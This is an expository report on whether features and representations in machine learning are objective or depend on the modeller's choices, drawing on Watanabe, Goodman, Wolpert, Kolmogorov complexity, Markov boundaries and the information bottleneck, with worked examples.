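# Whether features and representations in machine learning are objective or depend on the modeller's choices

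## What the question asks, and three senses of "objective"

A machine-learning program adjusts itself to examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote in advance. It works from a partial description of each example, made up of features. A feature is a property of an input, or a function of the input, that a model or a modeller uses to describe it, such as the age of a patient, the colour of an object in a photograph, or the number of times a word appears in an email. People choose some features by hand, and neural networks, which are programs built from layers of simple numerical units, learn others during training.

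The dispute is over where these features come from. The world may already be divided into them, so that any competent modeller with enough data would arrive at the same ones. Or they may depend on what somebody decided to record, to predict and to treat as the same. In *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, Culcu (2025) asks whether networks uncover the true factors that generated the data or build useful features. Philosophers argued about scientific theories in much the same terms, and physicists about entropy, long before anyone trained a network. A good part of the disagreement arises because people use the word "objective" in at least three senses.

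### How a system gets its features

Suppose a hospital wants a program that predicts which patients will return within a month. Somebody first decides what goes into the record, which might include age, blood pressure and diagnosis but probably not how many stairs the patient climbs to reach home. No later step can recover a quantity that nobody recorded, unless something else in the record correlates with it. An analyst may then compute new features from the recorded ones, such as body-mass index (weight divided by the square of height), and drop columns that look useless. This is harder with pixels from a camera or sound waves from a microphone. According to the textbook chapter *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, simpler methods often work badly on such raw inputs, so an engineer has to design useful features or a model has to learn them.

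*Principles of Representation Learning*, a set of course notes from Dalhousie University, describes a model that learns its representation as a pair of functions. A function φ turns the raw input x into a list of numbers, z = φ(x), and a simpler function g turns z into a prediction. The list z is the representation, which is the whole set of values, usually a vector, by which a model encodes an input. Training adjusts φ and g until the predictions come close to the right answers. Although nobody writes φ by hand, it depends on the data, the answers that count as right, the layout of the network and the training procedure, all of which people chose.

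Whether a representation is good depends on the task, even by the usual standard. MIT's *Representation Learning* quotes the textbook line that a good representation makes a subsequent learning task easier. A representation that is excellent for telling cats from dogs may be useless for telling morning from evening.

Researchers also switch between two uses of the word "feature". Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that people who study the insides of networks sometimes apply it to a component of the network, such as a neuron, and sometimes to a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the inner component the vehicle and the thing it stands for the content. A neuron's activity is a function of the input, so one can use it as a feature of that input without further argument, but the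 claim that the neuron stands for curves needs extra evidence. Williams and colleagues reserve "representation" for cases where some such claim holds. Many engineers use the word for any pattern of internal activity, and this looser use is convenient for asking where features come from.

### What a measurement keeps and what it discards

An observable is a quantity that an instrument or a dataset records. Mathematically, it is a function of the state of the thing observed, and usually many states give the same reading. Shalizi and Moore point out in *What Is a Macrostate?*, a paper on the foundations of statistical mechanics, that an observable therefore sorts the states into groups, one for each reading. These groups form a partition, which means that every possible state belongs to exactly one of them.

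The faces of a die can be partitioned in different ways, depending on what is recorded. Recording the number gives six groups of one face each. Recording only odd or even gives two groups, {1, 3, 5} and {2, 4, 6}, and recording only low or high gives a different two, {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}. The six-group partition is finer than the other two, and they are coarser than it, because anyone who knows the number can work out whether it is odd and whether it is high. The odd/even and low/high partitions are incomparable, because merging groups in one never produces the other. Someone who records both odd/even and low/high gets four groups, {1, 3}, {2}, {5} and {4, 6}, and still cannot tell a 1 from a 3 or a 4 from a 6.

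Coarse-graining means replacing detailed states with the groups of a partition, which discards the differences within each group. Recording a die roll as a number from 1 to 6 is already a coarse-graining, since a real die also has a position on the table, an orientation and a temperature. Players don't record those details because no game depends on them. This report's question already arises for the die, since 1 to 6 could be its natural description or only the one that suits players.

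Two modellers can describe something differently without making different choices, because their descriptions may produce the same partition. Labelling the faces a to f, for example, does not change the partition. Shalizi and Moore give the less trivial example of an ideal gas with a constant number of molecules, where measuring pressure and volume produces the same groups as measuring temperature and entropy.

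Entropy measures how much information a description carries. For a variable X it is

H[X] = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where p(x) is the probability of the value x and the sum runs over all the values. The unit is the bit, and the number gives the fewest yes-or-no distinctions that one needs, on average, to specify the value. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because one can mostly guess. Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another:

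I[X;Y] = H[X] + H[Y] − H[X,Y],

where H[X,Y] is the entropy of the pair taken together. Let X be the toss of a fair coin and Y a friend's report of it. If the friend always reports correctly, the pair has just two possible values and an entropy of 1 bit, so the mutual information is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. If the friend reports at random, the pair has four equally likely values and an entropy of 2 bits, which leaves nothing. A friend who gets it wrong one time in ten supplies 0.53 bits.

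For a fair die, recording the number gives 2.58 bits of information, and recording only whether it is odd or even gives 1 bit. So "the information in a throw of a die" has a single value only once somebody picks a partition of the outcomes.

Models also contain latent variables, which are not recorded in the data but are assumed to help explain it, such as the disease that causes a set of symptoms or the topic that influences the words of an article. Every learner also has to generalise beyond its examples. If all the triangles in the training pictures are red and all the squares are blue, the pictures don't determine whether a red square belongs with the triangles or the squares, but a trained program will still give an answer. Its inductive bias is whatever leads it to favour one generalisation over another that fits the data equally well.

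### Three things people mean by "objective"

A feature is objective in the absolute sense if the world alone fixes it, with no choice by a modeller. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* traces this idea to what Thomas Nagel called the "view from nowhere" and Bernard Williams the "absolute conception". For example, a room can feel hot to one visitor and cold to another while its temperature stays the same. On this view, temperature is a property of the room, while how hot it feels depends on the visitor. Nagel reaches the general idea in three steps. First, things cause our perceptions by acting on our bodies. Second, the qualities that cause our perceptions also act on other things when nobody is perceiving them, so they need not resemble the way they appear. Third, we can try to conceive of those qualities apart from any viewpoint. Such a conception would settle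 disputes between observers and explain why each of them sees what they see.

A view from nowhere, meaning knowledge independent of all human knowers, is hard to reach. Thomas Kuhn held that scientists always observe through a body of theoretical assumptions. The sociologist Harry Collins described a circle in experiments, in which scientists trust a result because the apparatus is reliable and trust the apparatus because it gives correct results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the prospects of a view from nowhere "fairly slim". *The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity* (Douglas, 2013) distinguishes eight senses of the word and omits this one, because nobody can tell in practice whether a piece of knowledge meets the standard. That objection is fair, but it concerns detection, and a division might exist in nature even if no test could confirm it.

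A feature is objective relative to a choice if the world fixes it once somebody has made a stated choice, for instance of what to observe or what to predict. A casino can choose whether to record if a die lands odd or even, but once it does, how often the die lands odd is a matter of fact. Shalizi and Moore defend a detailed version of this view for physics, in which the observer picks the variables and the dynamics of the system then determine which groupings of past observations, called causal states, predict those variables best. They write that "Nature has no preferred questions", though it does have definite answers. Being relative to a choice doesn't make a feature subjective, because once the choice is stated, anybody, including the person who made it, can be wrong about what follows from it.

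A feature is robust if it recurs across different modellers, training runs or methods. Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, describes the procedure as examining several independent ways of deriving, identifying or measuring something, looking for what stays the same across them, determining where the agreement holds and what it depends on, and explaining where it fails. Douglas calls this convergent objectivity and gives the example of a birdwatcher who checks a bird's colouring against its song.

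Wimsatt uses arithmetic to show why agreement between independent methods is valuable. If each of m independent methods fails with probability p, the chance that all of them fail is p to the power m, so three methods that each fail one time in ten will all fail together only once in a thousand. But if a single shared flaw causes all the failures, the chance stays at one in ten however many methods one adds. Wimsatt calls it "illusory robustness" when people wrongly assume that methods are independent. Agreement between models raises a separate worry, and *Robustness Reexamined* (Harris, 2025) examines the limits of inferring support for a hypothesis from such agreement.

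### How the senses come apart

*What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) describes a controlled experiment that separates these senses rather well. Hermann and Lampinen generated images that each showed one of ten shapes, in one of ten textures and one of ten colours, so they knew the latent variables behind every image. They trained two standard image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, to name the shape, the texture or the colour. Then they froze each network and used a linear classifier, called a decoder, to try to identify all three features from its upper layers. The decoder's accuracy showed how much of a feature one could still extract.

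The pictures came from the same pool throughout, but the training target clearly changed how easily each feature could be decoded. Compared with an untrained network, training on shape made shape easier to decode, unless the decoder was already near perfect, and made colour and texture harder to decode, though still possible at better than chance. Training on colour or texture likewise favoured that feature over the others. Which features the network represents strongly therefore has a definite answer once the target is chosen, but the answer changes with the target, so those features are objective relative to a choice and not in the absolute sense.

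Hermann and Lampinen then arranged the data so that two features predicted the label equally well, as they would if every triangle were red and every red thing a triangle. In both architectures, colour was easier to decode than shape when those two competed, and shape was easier to decode than texture. In AlexNet, shape became harder to decode from some layers than it had been before training, although it predicted the label perfectly. The untrained networks already showed the same ranking.

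Nothing in the labels favoured colour over shape, so the more likely reason the two architectures agree on colour is an inductive bias they share. A researcher who saw only the trained networks could wrongly conclude that colour is what distinguishes the objects. Hermann and Lampinen also kept the initial weights fixed across experiments, so runs of the same architecture may not have been independent from the start. And they found that features which are easy to extract give more consistent representations from run to run than hard ones do, so consistency partly measures how easy a feature is to extract.

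A feature's usefulness also doesn't guarantee that a network will represent it strongly. In some of Hermann and Lampinen's tests, an easy feature that was a weak predictor of the label suppressed a harder feature that predicted it better.

*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) makes it less likely that these results, which came from small synthetic datasets, are a quirk of two old image networks. In its experiments, networks represented simpler features and features learned earlier more strongly, even when the features played equivalent parts in the output. The pattern held across a range of models and optimizers, the procedures that adjust a network's weights. A bias that widespread will persist across most of the comparisons a researcher would think of making. Agreement between methods is still some evidence, but it is stronger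 evidence when the methods have different known biases.

### Found, made, or relative to a purpose

Some philosophers hold that the world has natural divisions, traditionally called natural kinds. Culcu describes a related view, structural realism, on which structures exist independently in nature and science discovers them. Researchers who hope to carve a network at its joints tend towards this view, and Williams and colleagues criticise them for assuming a "One True Decomposition". Realists have to explain why, in many cases, quite different descriptions of the same thing all work. Others treat divisions as conventions. Culcu calls this view structural idealism, on which people impose structures on experience in order to organise and predict it. Culcu placed three of five machine-learning papers in this group and none among the realists, but one person's coding of five papers is little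 evidence about a field. Conventionalists have to explain why some conventions predict far better than others, since people don't choose which ones do. Still others think that divisions are real relative to a purpose or a scale, a family of views that includes Daniel Dennett's account of "real patterns". Part of the motive, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perspectivism in Science*, is that science has several successful models that seem to contradict one another, which realists need to explain. Williams and colleagues favour explanatory pluralism, judging a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention in a given research context. Such a view leaves open how much the divisions depend on the purpose and how much on the system.

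## Why data alone do not fix what is similar or what comes next

A learner usually treats a new case the way it treated similar old cases. Which cases count as similar depends on a prior preference for some properties over others, not on the data alone, so a modeller can influence the result beyond supplying the records. The simplest argument that similarity requires such a preference is a counting argument.

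### The ugly duckling theorem

In 1969 the physicist Satosi Watanabe proved that any two distinct things are as similar as any other two if every possible property counts equally. This is called the ugly duckling theorem, after Hans Christian Andersen's story, because by this count a duckling resembles a swan as much as one swan resembles another.

Watanabe's proof treats predicates extensionally, which means that two predicates true of the same objects count as one. Each predicate is then a subset of the objects. Each of the n objects can be either in or out of a subset, so there are 2ⁿ predicates. A predicate true of any two given objects must include both, and only the other n − 2 objects can vary. Every pair of objects therefore shares the same number of predicates, 2ⁿ⁻².

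Three birds have eight predicates, and it isn't hard to think of an ordinary description for each.

| True of | Possible description | Weight if colour matters | Weight if the nest matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| none of them | fish | 1 | 1 |
| swan A | wears a ring | 1 | 1 |
| swan B | hatched in the south nest | 1 | 1 |
| duckling | grey | 1 | 1 |
| swan A, swan B | white | 5 | 1 |
| swan A, duckling | hatched in the north nest | 1 | 5 |
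| swan B, duckling | wears no ring | 1 | 1 |
| all three | bird | 1 | 1 |

If all eight predicates count equally, each pair shares two. The swans are both white and both birds, while swan A and the duckling both hatched in the north nest and are both birds. Raising the weight of "white" from 1 to 5 gives the swans a shared weight of 6, while each still shares only 2 with the duckling, so the duckling looks like the odd one out. If the north nest gets the 5 instead, swan A and the duckling become the most similar pair.

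Even if similarity is measured by counting shared features from a dataset's short list, rather than all possible predicates, the result depends on the list. Two lists that carry exactly the same information can give different results. For example, a record might note whether each bird is white and whether it is large. Bird 1 is white and large, bird 2 is white and small, and bird 3 is dark and small, so birds 1 and 3 are the least alike because they differ in both features. If "large" is replaced with "matching", which is true of birds that are either white and large or dark and small, then birds 1 and 3 are matching and bird 2 is not. The least similar pair is now birds 2 and 3. Anyone who knows a bird's colour and whether it is matching can work out its size, so both records distinguish the same birds and produce the same partition, but that partition does not determine which birds are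 most alike.

Adding features to the list without favouring any doesn't help either. There are sixteen possible yes-or-no functions of two yes-or-no features, and if the list includes all sixteen, any two distinguishable birds agree on exactly eight.

### Grue

Nelson Goodman had already raised a similar problem about prediction in 1954. Call an object grue if somebody examines it before 2100 and it is green, or if nobody examines it before 2100 and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but they imply different colours for emeralds first examined in 2100 or later.

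Goodman argued that the date in grue's definition makes the predicate seem artificial only to people who start with green and blue. Suppose bleen applies to things that are blue if examined before 2100 and green otherwise. A person who grew up with grue and bleen would have to define green as "grue if examined before 2100, and bleen if not", and would think green was the artificial predicate.

Goodman's solution was to prefer predicates that people have often used in past predictions, which he called entrenched. That describes what people do fairly well, but it doesn't explain why the habit should keep working. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, separate Goodman's puzzle from David Hume's older question of whether induction has any justification. Even if past patterns were guaranteed to continue, we would still have to decide which of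 the many past patterns to extend. The puzzle also arises for grue-like causal variables.

Goodman made the same complaint about similarity in a 1972 essay, arguing that calling two things similar is empty until one says how they are similar. At an airport, a bystander might group suitcases by colour and shape, a pilot by weight and a passenger by destination. The psychologists Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin observed in 1985 that plums and lawnmowers share endlessly many properties, since both weigh less than 10,000 kilograms, less than 10,001 kilograms, and so on.

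### Why green might still be better than grue

In "Natural Kinds" (1969), W. V. Quine argued that people and animals are born with a spacing of qualities, a sense that some things are more alike than others. A child can learn "yellow" from a handful of examples only because some shades already look alike to the child. Quine explained the success of this spacing by natural selection, since creatures whose predictions kept failing tended to die before they reproduced.

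The evolutionary explanation relies on biology, which is itself an inductive science. Quine accepted this circularity because he thought nobody could justify science from outside it. A more awkward problem is that selection acts only on the past. It could not have favoured ancestors who sorted fruit by green over ancestors who sorted it by grue, because both would have eaten the same fruit. An inherited sense of similarity also fits the problems that mattered for survival, so colour is prominent in human perception even though it is unimportant in physics. The nearest equivalent to this inheritance in a neural network is the bias it has before training. In Hermann and Lampinen's experiments, colour was already easier to decode than shape in untrained networks.

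David Lewis argued in 1983 that some properties are more natural than others. Perfectly natural properties, perhaps mass and charge, account for real resemblance between things, and other properties are less natural the longer their definitions in terms of the perfectly natural ones. On this view, Watanabe's count shouldn't include all 2ⁿ subsets, because most of them don't correspond to any real resemblance. If Lewis is right, some features are objective in the absolute sense, but his view makes it hard to explain how anyone could find out which ones. A physicist who worked with grue-like quantities could insist that those were the natural ones, and every observation so far would fit. The ranking also gives little help with the features that machine-learning systems use, since a definition of "cat" in terms of mass and charge would be far too long to use.

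Richard Boyd looked for the difference in causes instead. He described natural kinds as clusters of properties that occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. Ducks share webbed feet, flat bills and waterproof feathers because of common descent, interbreeding and similar development, though a particular duck may lack one of these traits. The shared mechanism explains why seeing some of the traits lets one predict the rest. No known mechanism holds together green things examined before 2100 and blue things examined later. Boyd's account also gives researchers a mechanism to investigate. But somebody has to decide how reliably the properties must occur together and which mechanisms count. The philosopher Carl Craver argued in 2009 that researchers' interests partly determine where one mechanism ends and when two mechanisms are of the same type. Boyd's kinds therefore seem objective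 relative to a choice of what to explain, which still makes them much more objective than mere conventions.

### No free lunch

David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem, from the 1990s, applies this worry to whole learning algorithms. Suppose there are finitely many possible inputs, each with a correct label of 0 or 1, and let the target function be the rule that gives the correct labels. A learner sees the labels of some inputs and guesses the others. Wolpert measured its error only on the inputs that were missing from the training data, and averaged over all possible target functions with equal weight. In this setting, every learner A has the same expected error:

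E[error of A on unseen inputs] = 1/2.

For example, suppose the inputs are pairs of bits and the training data contain every pair except 11, with 00 labelled 0 and both 01 and 10 labelled 1. The two target functions that fit these labels are OR (at least one bit is 1) and XOR (exactly one bit is 1).

| Input | Training label | OR | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
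| 11 | unseen | 1 | 0 |

A learner that guesses 1 for the unseen input, 11, is right if the target is OR and wrong if it is XOR. There are eight ways to label the three training inputs, and each leaves two possible targets that disagree only about 11. So each of the 2⁸ = 256 possible learners is right about 11 for eight of the sixteen targets and wrong for the other eight.

Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. In cross-validation, for example, a researcher holds back part of the data and picks the method that predicts it best. On Wolpert's view, this has no more formal justification than anti-cross-validation, which picks the method that predicts it worst.

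The result depends heavily on the equal weights. Giving all sixteen targets the same weight amounts to tossing a separate fair coin for each input's label. The toss for 11 is independent of the other three, so the training labels have zero mutual information with the label the learner must guess. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite a 1995 analysis by Rao and colleagues, who called this "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible". If OR were three times as likely as XOR, a learner that guessed 1 in the example would be right three times out of four.

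Equal weighting is a strong assumption about the world, even though it can look like an admission of ignorance. According to the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, someone who gives equal probability to every sequence of outcomes is certain in advance that the world is irregular. Wolpert accepted that the real distribution might be uneven, and that this would explain why some algorithms work better in practice. But he argued that an uneven distribution could favour either of two algorithms, so users must justify assuming one that favours theirs. He also averaged over the possible distributions and again found the algorithms equivalent. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this second average needs justification as much as the first did, and that Wolpert has to supply it. This seems right, because a critic of the equal weights doesn't have to know the correct ones.

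A weaker result, which needs no averaging, is that every algorithm that takes only data as input does badly in some situations where another algorithm does well. Hilary Putnam proved this for prediction, and *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) presents the proof. Given any computable method that assigns probabilities to the next bit of a sequence, we can build a sequence by running the method at each step and writing down a bit to which it gave a probability of at most one half. This sequence is computable, so another program can predict it perfectly, but the probability that the original method gives to the correct next bit never approaches one.

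Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that this is less damaging than it looks, because many standard algorithms take a second input besides the data. The second input is a model class, the set of candidate rules that a modeller is willing to consider. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, use the example of a shopper who wants to tell good mangoes from bad by colour and softness. Each mango is a point in a square, and the shopper might decide to consider only rules that divide the square with a straight line. Let H be this class, L(h) the chance that rule h misclassifies a new mango, and ĥ the rule in H that makes the fewest mistakes on the mangoes tasted so far. Then for any margin ε and any failure rate δ, a large enough sample ensures that

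Prob[L(ĥ) − min L(h) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ,

where the minimum runs over all the rules in H. In other words, the line that did best on the sample will probably do nearly as well as the best line there is. This holds whatever the mangoes are like, as long as the old and new ones come independently from the same source. It requires H to have finite capacity, which roughly means that the class is not flexible enough to fit every possible set of labels. Choosing the line that makes the most mistakes comes with no such guarantee, so relative to H some algorithms really are better than others.

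The guarantee doesn't cover the choice of the model class H. If good mangoes form a ring in the middle of the square, every straight line will classify them poorly. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) likewise allows a justification relative to a model class but no absolute justification for any class. The objectivity is therefore relative to the choice of model class. People choose the class partly from what they know about mangoes and partly for convenience, and Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning*, finds value judgements among the reasons too.

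Hume's sceptic can still ask what supports the assumption behind H. Sterkenburg and Grünwald borrow Elliott Sober's point that even if every induction needs some assumption, there need not be one assumption that they all need. A shopper relies on beliefs about fruit, not on a general principle that nature is uniform. Those beliefs need support from other inductions, and so on without end, so the sceptic isn't refuted. But it is much easier to investigate whether soft mangoes taste better than whether the universe is regular.

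### Simplicity as a neutral bias

If a learner has to have a bias, the most appealing one is a preference for simple rules, known as Occam's razor. It would be especially appealing if simplicity could be measured without choosing a language. The usual measure is Kolmogorov complexity, K_U(x), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a universal computer U (one that can run any program) print x and stop. A very short program can print a million zeros, but a list of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the list itself.

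The length depends on the computer, or equivalently on the programming language, but only up to a limit. According to the invariance theorem, for any two universal computers U and V there is a constant c such that

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c for every x.

This is because U can imitate V by running a program of some length c. Putting this program in front of V's shortest program for x gives a program that prints x on U. As *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) explains, c does not depend on x. The same argument works with U and V swapped, perhaps with a different constant, so we can take c to be the larger of the two.

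The constant becomes negligible as the sequence gets longer. If c is 1,000 bits, the complexities that the two computers assign to a sequence of a million symbols differ by at most a thousandth of a bit per symbol. For a fixed, finite dataset, however, the constant can determine the result, because one can always design a universal computer that prints that dataset in response to a one-bit program. Sterkenburg notes that if one can pick the two computers after seeing the sequence, the difference between the complexities they assign to it can take any value.

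The same difficulty arises in comparing two hypotheses. If one is simpler than the other by more than 2c bits on U, it is also simpler on V, because switching computers can raise its length by at most c and lower the other's by at most c. If the gap is smaller, the order can reverse. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" are both short sentences, and each is the shorter one in some language. Collecting more emeralds before 2100 doesn't help, since both hypotheses still fit and their lengths don't change. Lewis's natural properties would solve this by supplying a preferred language, but the preference for "green" would then rest on naturalness rather than simplicity.

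In 1964, Ray Solomonoff used this idea to build a general method of prediction. It combines the predictions of all programs and gives more initial weight to shorter ones. Sterkenburg proves that such a mixture's total extra loss, compared with any predictor in it, is at most −log₂ w bits, where w is that predictor's initial weight. If a predictor starts with a weight of 1/1024, the mixture's extra loss is at most 10 bits, however long the sequence runs. That loss becomes negligible over an endless sequence, but it may remain significant for a learner with little data. Solomonoff's predictor is also uncomputable. Any working approximation is computable, so Putnam's construction produces a sequence that it fails to predict well.

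### Is the world simple, or only the data?

Even without a perfectly neutral measure, real data could be so regular that any reasonable preference for simplicity does well. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) offer evidence for this in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*. They start from the fact that most possible datasets are incompressible, because there are far fewer short programs than datasets. At most one string in 512 can be shortened by 10 bits or more. Wolpert's equal weighting therefore puts almost all the weight on datasets with no usable pattern.

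Goldblum and colleagues then used trained networks to compress the labels of real datasets, counting the network's parameters and the decompression code as part of the compressed file. For most of their tables, and for two standard collections of small photographs, this file was still much smaller than a direct list of the labels. They also arranged the columns of tables about subjects such as airline delays into artificial images and gave these to networks built for photographs. The networks did well, although nothing in such a table corresponds to neighbouring pixels. When they gave the language model GPT-3 number sequences generated by short formulas, the probability it assigned to a sequence fell roughly exponentially as the formula got longer. Untrained language models with random parameters also favoured repetitive sequences.

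The compression results are strong evidence that real labels are not random. Changing the programming language would not alter this conclusion, because the savings are large compared with the length of any ordinary program for translating between languages. The results provide much less evidence about which of two fairly simple rules to prefer. In the number experiments, the researchers also chose the language in which they measured simplicity. It had addition, multiplication and integer division, and a different set of operations would have made other sequences simple.

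Large networks can often fit their training data perfectly and still predict well. Many researchers explain this by saying that training favours the simplest of the rules that fit, and Sterkenburg and colleagues object to explanations of this kind. The theorem about mangoes concerns the capacity of a class of rules, not the simplicity of any rule in it. A small class of very complicated rules has low capacity, while the class of curves y = sin(αx) has infinite capacity even though it has only one adjustable number. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for single rules. Some published bounds apply to single rules, but they are tight only if the rules that fit the data are also short under a prior someone has chosen. Preferring simple rules is therefore a substantive assumption, and calling it "Occam's razor" makes it sound like an established principle.

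A similar exchange followed a 2025 paper by Mingard and colleagues, who set a network's parameters at random and recorded which yes-or-no functions it computed. Functions that a standard file-compression method could shorten came up far more often, which Mingard and colleagues saw as resembling Solomonoff's ideal. Sterkenburg thinks the finding is interesting but the comparison unhelpful, because the bias they found matches one type of compression, and researchers still need to learn which kinds of data suit that bias. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) also criticises learning theory for requiring an uneven prior and then leaving the choice of prior to human design.

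If simple rules do predict well, the reason may be that the world itself is simple. Sterkenburg and colleagues doubt this as a general claim, and *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) objects that scientists find simple things alongside complex ones. Another possible reason is that people make the data simple when they decide what to record, how to classify it and what to leave out. Sterkenburg and colleagues think this could be part of the answer, though it fits text copied from the internet less well, since nobody arranged that text to help a learner. The airline tables don't show which explanation is right, because they record real delays in columns that people designed.

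A 2017 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, which Sterkenburg and colleagues also discuss, bears on whether one bias is as good as another. Zhang and colleagues trained image networks on ordinary photographs, first with the correct labels and then with random ones. The networks fitted both sets of training labels almost perfectly, but they predicted new photographs well after training on the real labels and failed after training on the random ones. Wolpert's equal weighting assumes random labels, and the networks' bias was useless on those, as his theorem requires, but the same bias worked on the real labels.

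So Watanabe and Wolpert were right that a learner needs some weighting of properties or rules, and the photographs alone don't supply it. Concluding that all weightings are equally good also requires assuming that real labels behave like random ones, which is false for these photographs. A weighting that works on one source of data may still fail on another. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) links the preference for simple features both to good predictions on data like the training data and to misleading shortcuts when the data change. For example, a network that learned to recognise cows by the grass behind them would do well on cows in fields but fail on cows on beaches.

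## Selecting features for a chosen target

A modeller who knows what to predict no longer has to give every property the same weight, because a property matters only if it helps with the prediction. Wing length is very useful for predicting whether a bird can fly, while the colour of its ring is irrelevant. Feature selection is the search for the recorded variables needed for a prediction, and statisticians have defined exactly what it should find.

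### The set that makes the rest irrelevant

Let Y be the target and X the full set of recorded variables. A Markov blanket of Y is a set M of those variables that makes all the others irrelevant:

Y ⊥ (X \ M) | M.

M is a Markov blanket of Y if, once we know M, the rest of the record gives no more information about Y. The whole record is always a blanket, so the interesting case is a minimal one. *Uncovering Meanings of Embeddings via Partial Orthogonality* (2023) defines a Markov boundary as a blanket that contains no smaller blanket.

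A boundary can contain variables that look useless one at a time. Suppose X1 and X2 record two fair coin tosses as 0 or 1, and Y = X1 xor X2, which is 1 if the coins differ. Given X1 alone, Y is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so I(X1;Y) = 0, and the same is true of X2. Together they determine Y, so the pair carries 1 bit of information about it. The boundary is {X1, X2}, but an analyst who scored each column separately, a common shortcut, would discard both.

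A duplicated variable can give a target more than one Markov boundary. Suppose a shop wants to predict ice-cream sales and records the temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. Either column makes the other irrelevant, so each is a Markov boundary on its own, and collecting more data would not give a reason to choose one over the other.

The boundary is unique if the distribution has what statisticians call the intersection property. *A Theoretical Analysis on Independence-driven Importance Weighting for Covariate-shift Generalization* (2021) writes it as

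Y ⊥ V1 | (S ∪ V2) and Y ⊥ V2 | (S ∪ V1) ⟹ Y ⊥ (V1 ∪ V2) | S.

If V1 adds nothing to V2, and V2 adds nothing to V1, the property requires that the two together add nothing to the remaining variables S. The two temperature columns violate it, because each makes the other redundant but together they are informative. Judea Pearl proved in 1988 that the property guarantees a single boundary, and *Markov Boundary Discovery with Ridge Regularized Linear Models* (2015) warns that deterministic relations between variables can violate it. *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021) notes that the property holds when every combination of values has some chance of occurring. Two coin tosses meet this condition, but the temperature columns don't, because no day is both 20°C and 50°F.

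*Causal inference in degenerate systems* (2017) gives an exact test for whether Y has a unique boundary. The test uses the set of variables that nothing else in the record can replace, so that dropping any one of them loses information about Y. Every blanket must include this set, and the boundary is unique exactly when the set is itself a boundary. Both coins pass this test. Each temperature column can be replaced, so in that case the set is empty and predicts nothing.

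Having two temperature columns does little harm, because both produce the same partition of days. *Compositional Covariate Importance Testing via Partial Conjunction of Bivariate Hypotheses* (2025) gives a more troubling example. Take a mixture of four ingredients whose shares always add up to 1, and let Y be the sum of the first two shares plus random noise. Shares 1 and 2 form a Markov boundary, but so do shares 3 and 4, because their sum determines the sum of the other two. Two analysts could therefore name different ingredients as the ones that matter, and both would be right. If Y instead depends on the first share plus 0.999 times the second, only the first pair is a boundary (leaving aside trivial sets that omit just one variable). But telling 0.999 from 1 would require an enormous sample, so analysts with realistic datasets may be unable to identify the boundary even when it is unique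 in theory. *Uncovering Meanings of Embeddings* finds that the intersection property rarely holds for embeddings, the vectors that networks use to represent things such as words.

Which features are selected also depends on which columns have been created. If someone adds a third column, Z, to the coin record, indicating whether the coins differ, Z alone is a boundary for Y. The pair {X1, X2} is still a boundary, despite having twice as many variables, because neither coin can be dropped from it.

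### How much detail to keep

Selection keeps or drops whole columns, but a modeller can also build a new summary, T, out of the record X. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (2000), in *The information bottleneck method*, proposed choosing T to minimise

I(X;T) − βI(T;Y).

I(X;T) measures how many bits T keeps about the original observation X, and I(T;Y) measures how many of those bits are about the target Y. *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020) calls these quantities complexity and relevance. The number β is how many bits of complexity the modeller will accept for one more bit of relevance.

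*To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023) uses the data processing inequality to show that T can't contain more information about Y than X does, because T comes from X alone. T also can't contain more information about Y than it contains about X, so if β is 1 or less, no summary does better than a blank one. A larger β can make it worth keeping some information about X, and which information to keep depends on Y.

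A deck of cards without its aces has 48 cards, half of them low (2 to 7) and half high (8 to king). Somebody draws a card at random. With β = 3, four possible summaries score as follows, where lower is better.

| Summary T | Bits kept about the card | Score if Y is colour | Score if Y is high or low |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| red or black | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| high or low | 1 | 1 | −2 |
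| the exact card | 5.58 | 2.58 | 2.58 |

For a card drawn from a deck, the best one-bit summary for predicting colour carries no information about whether the card is high or low, and the best one for predicting high or low carries none about colour. Both summaries keep the same amount of information about the card, so the deck alone doesn't determine which is better without a choice of what the summary is for.

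Choosing a target doesn't always determine which feature to select. If the target is a playing card's suit and there is room for only one bit, the feature could separate red suits from black, hearts and spades from diamonds and clubs, or hearts and clubs from diamonds and spades. These options are equally good because each supplies one of the two bits needed to identify the suit.

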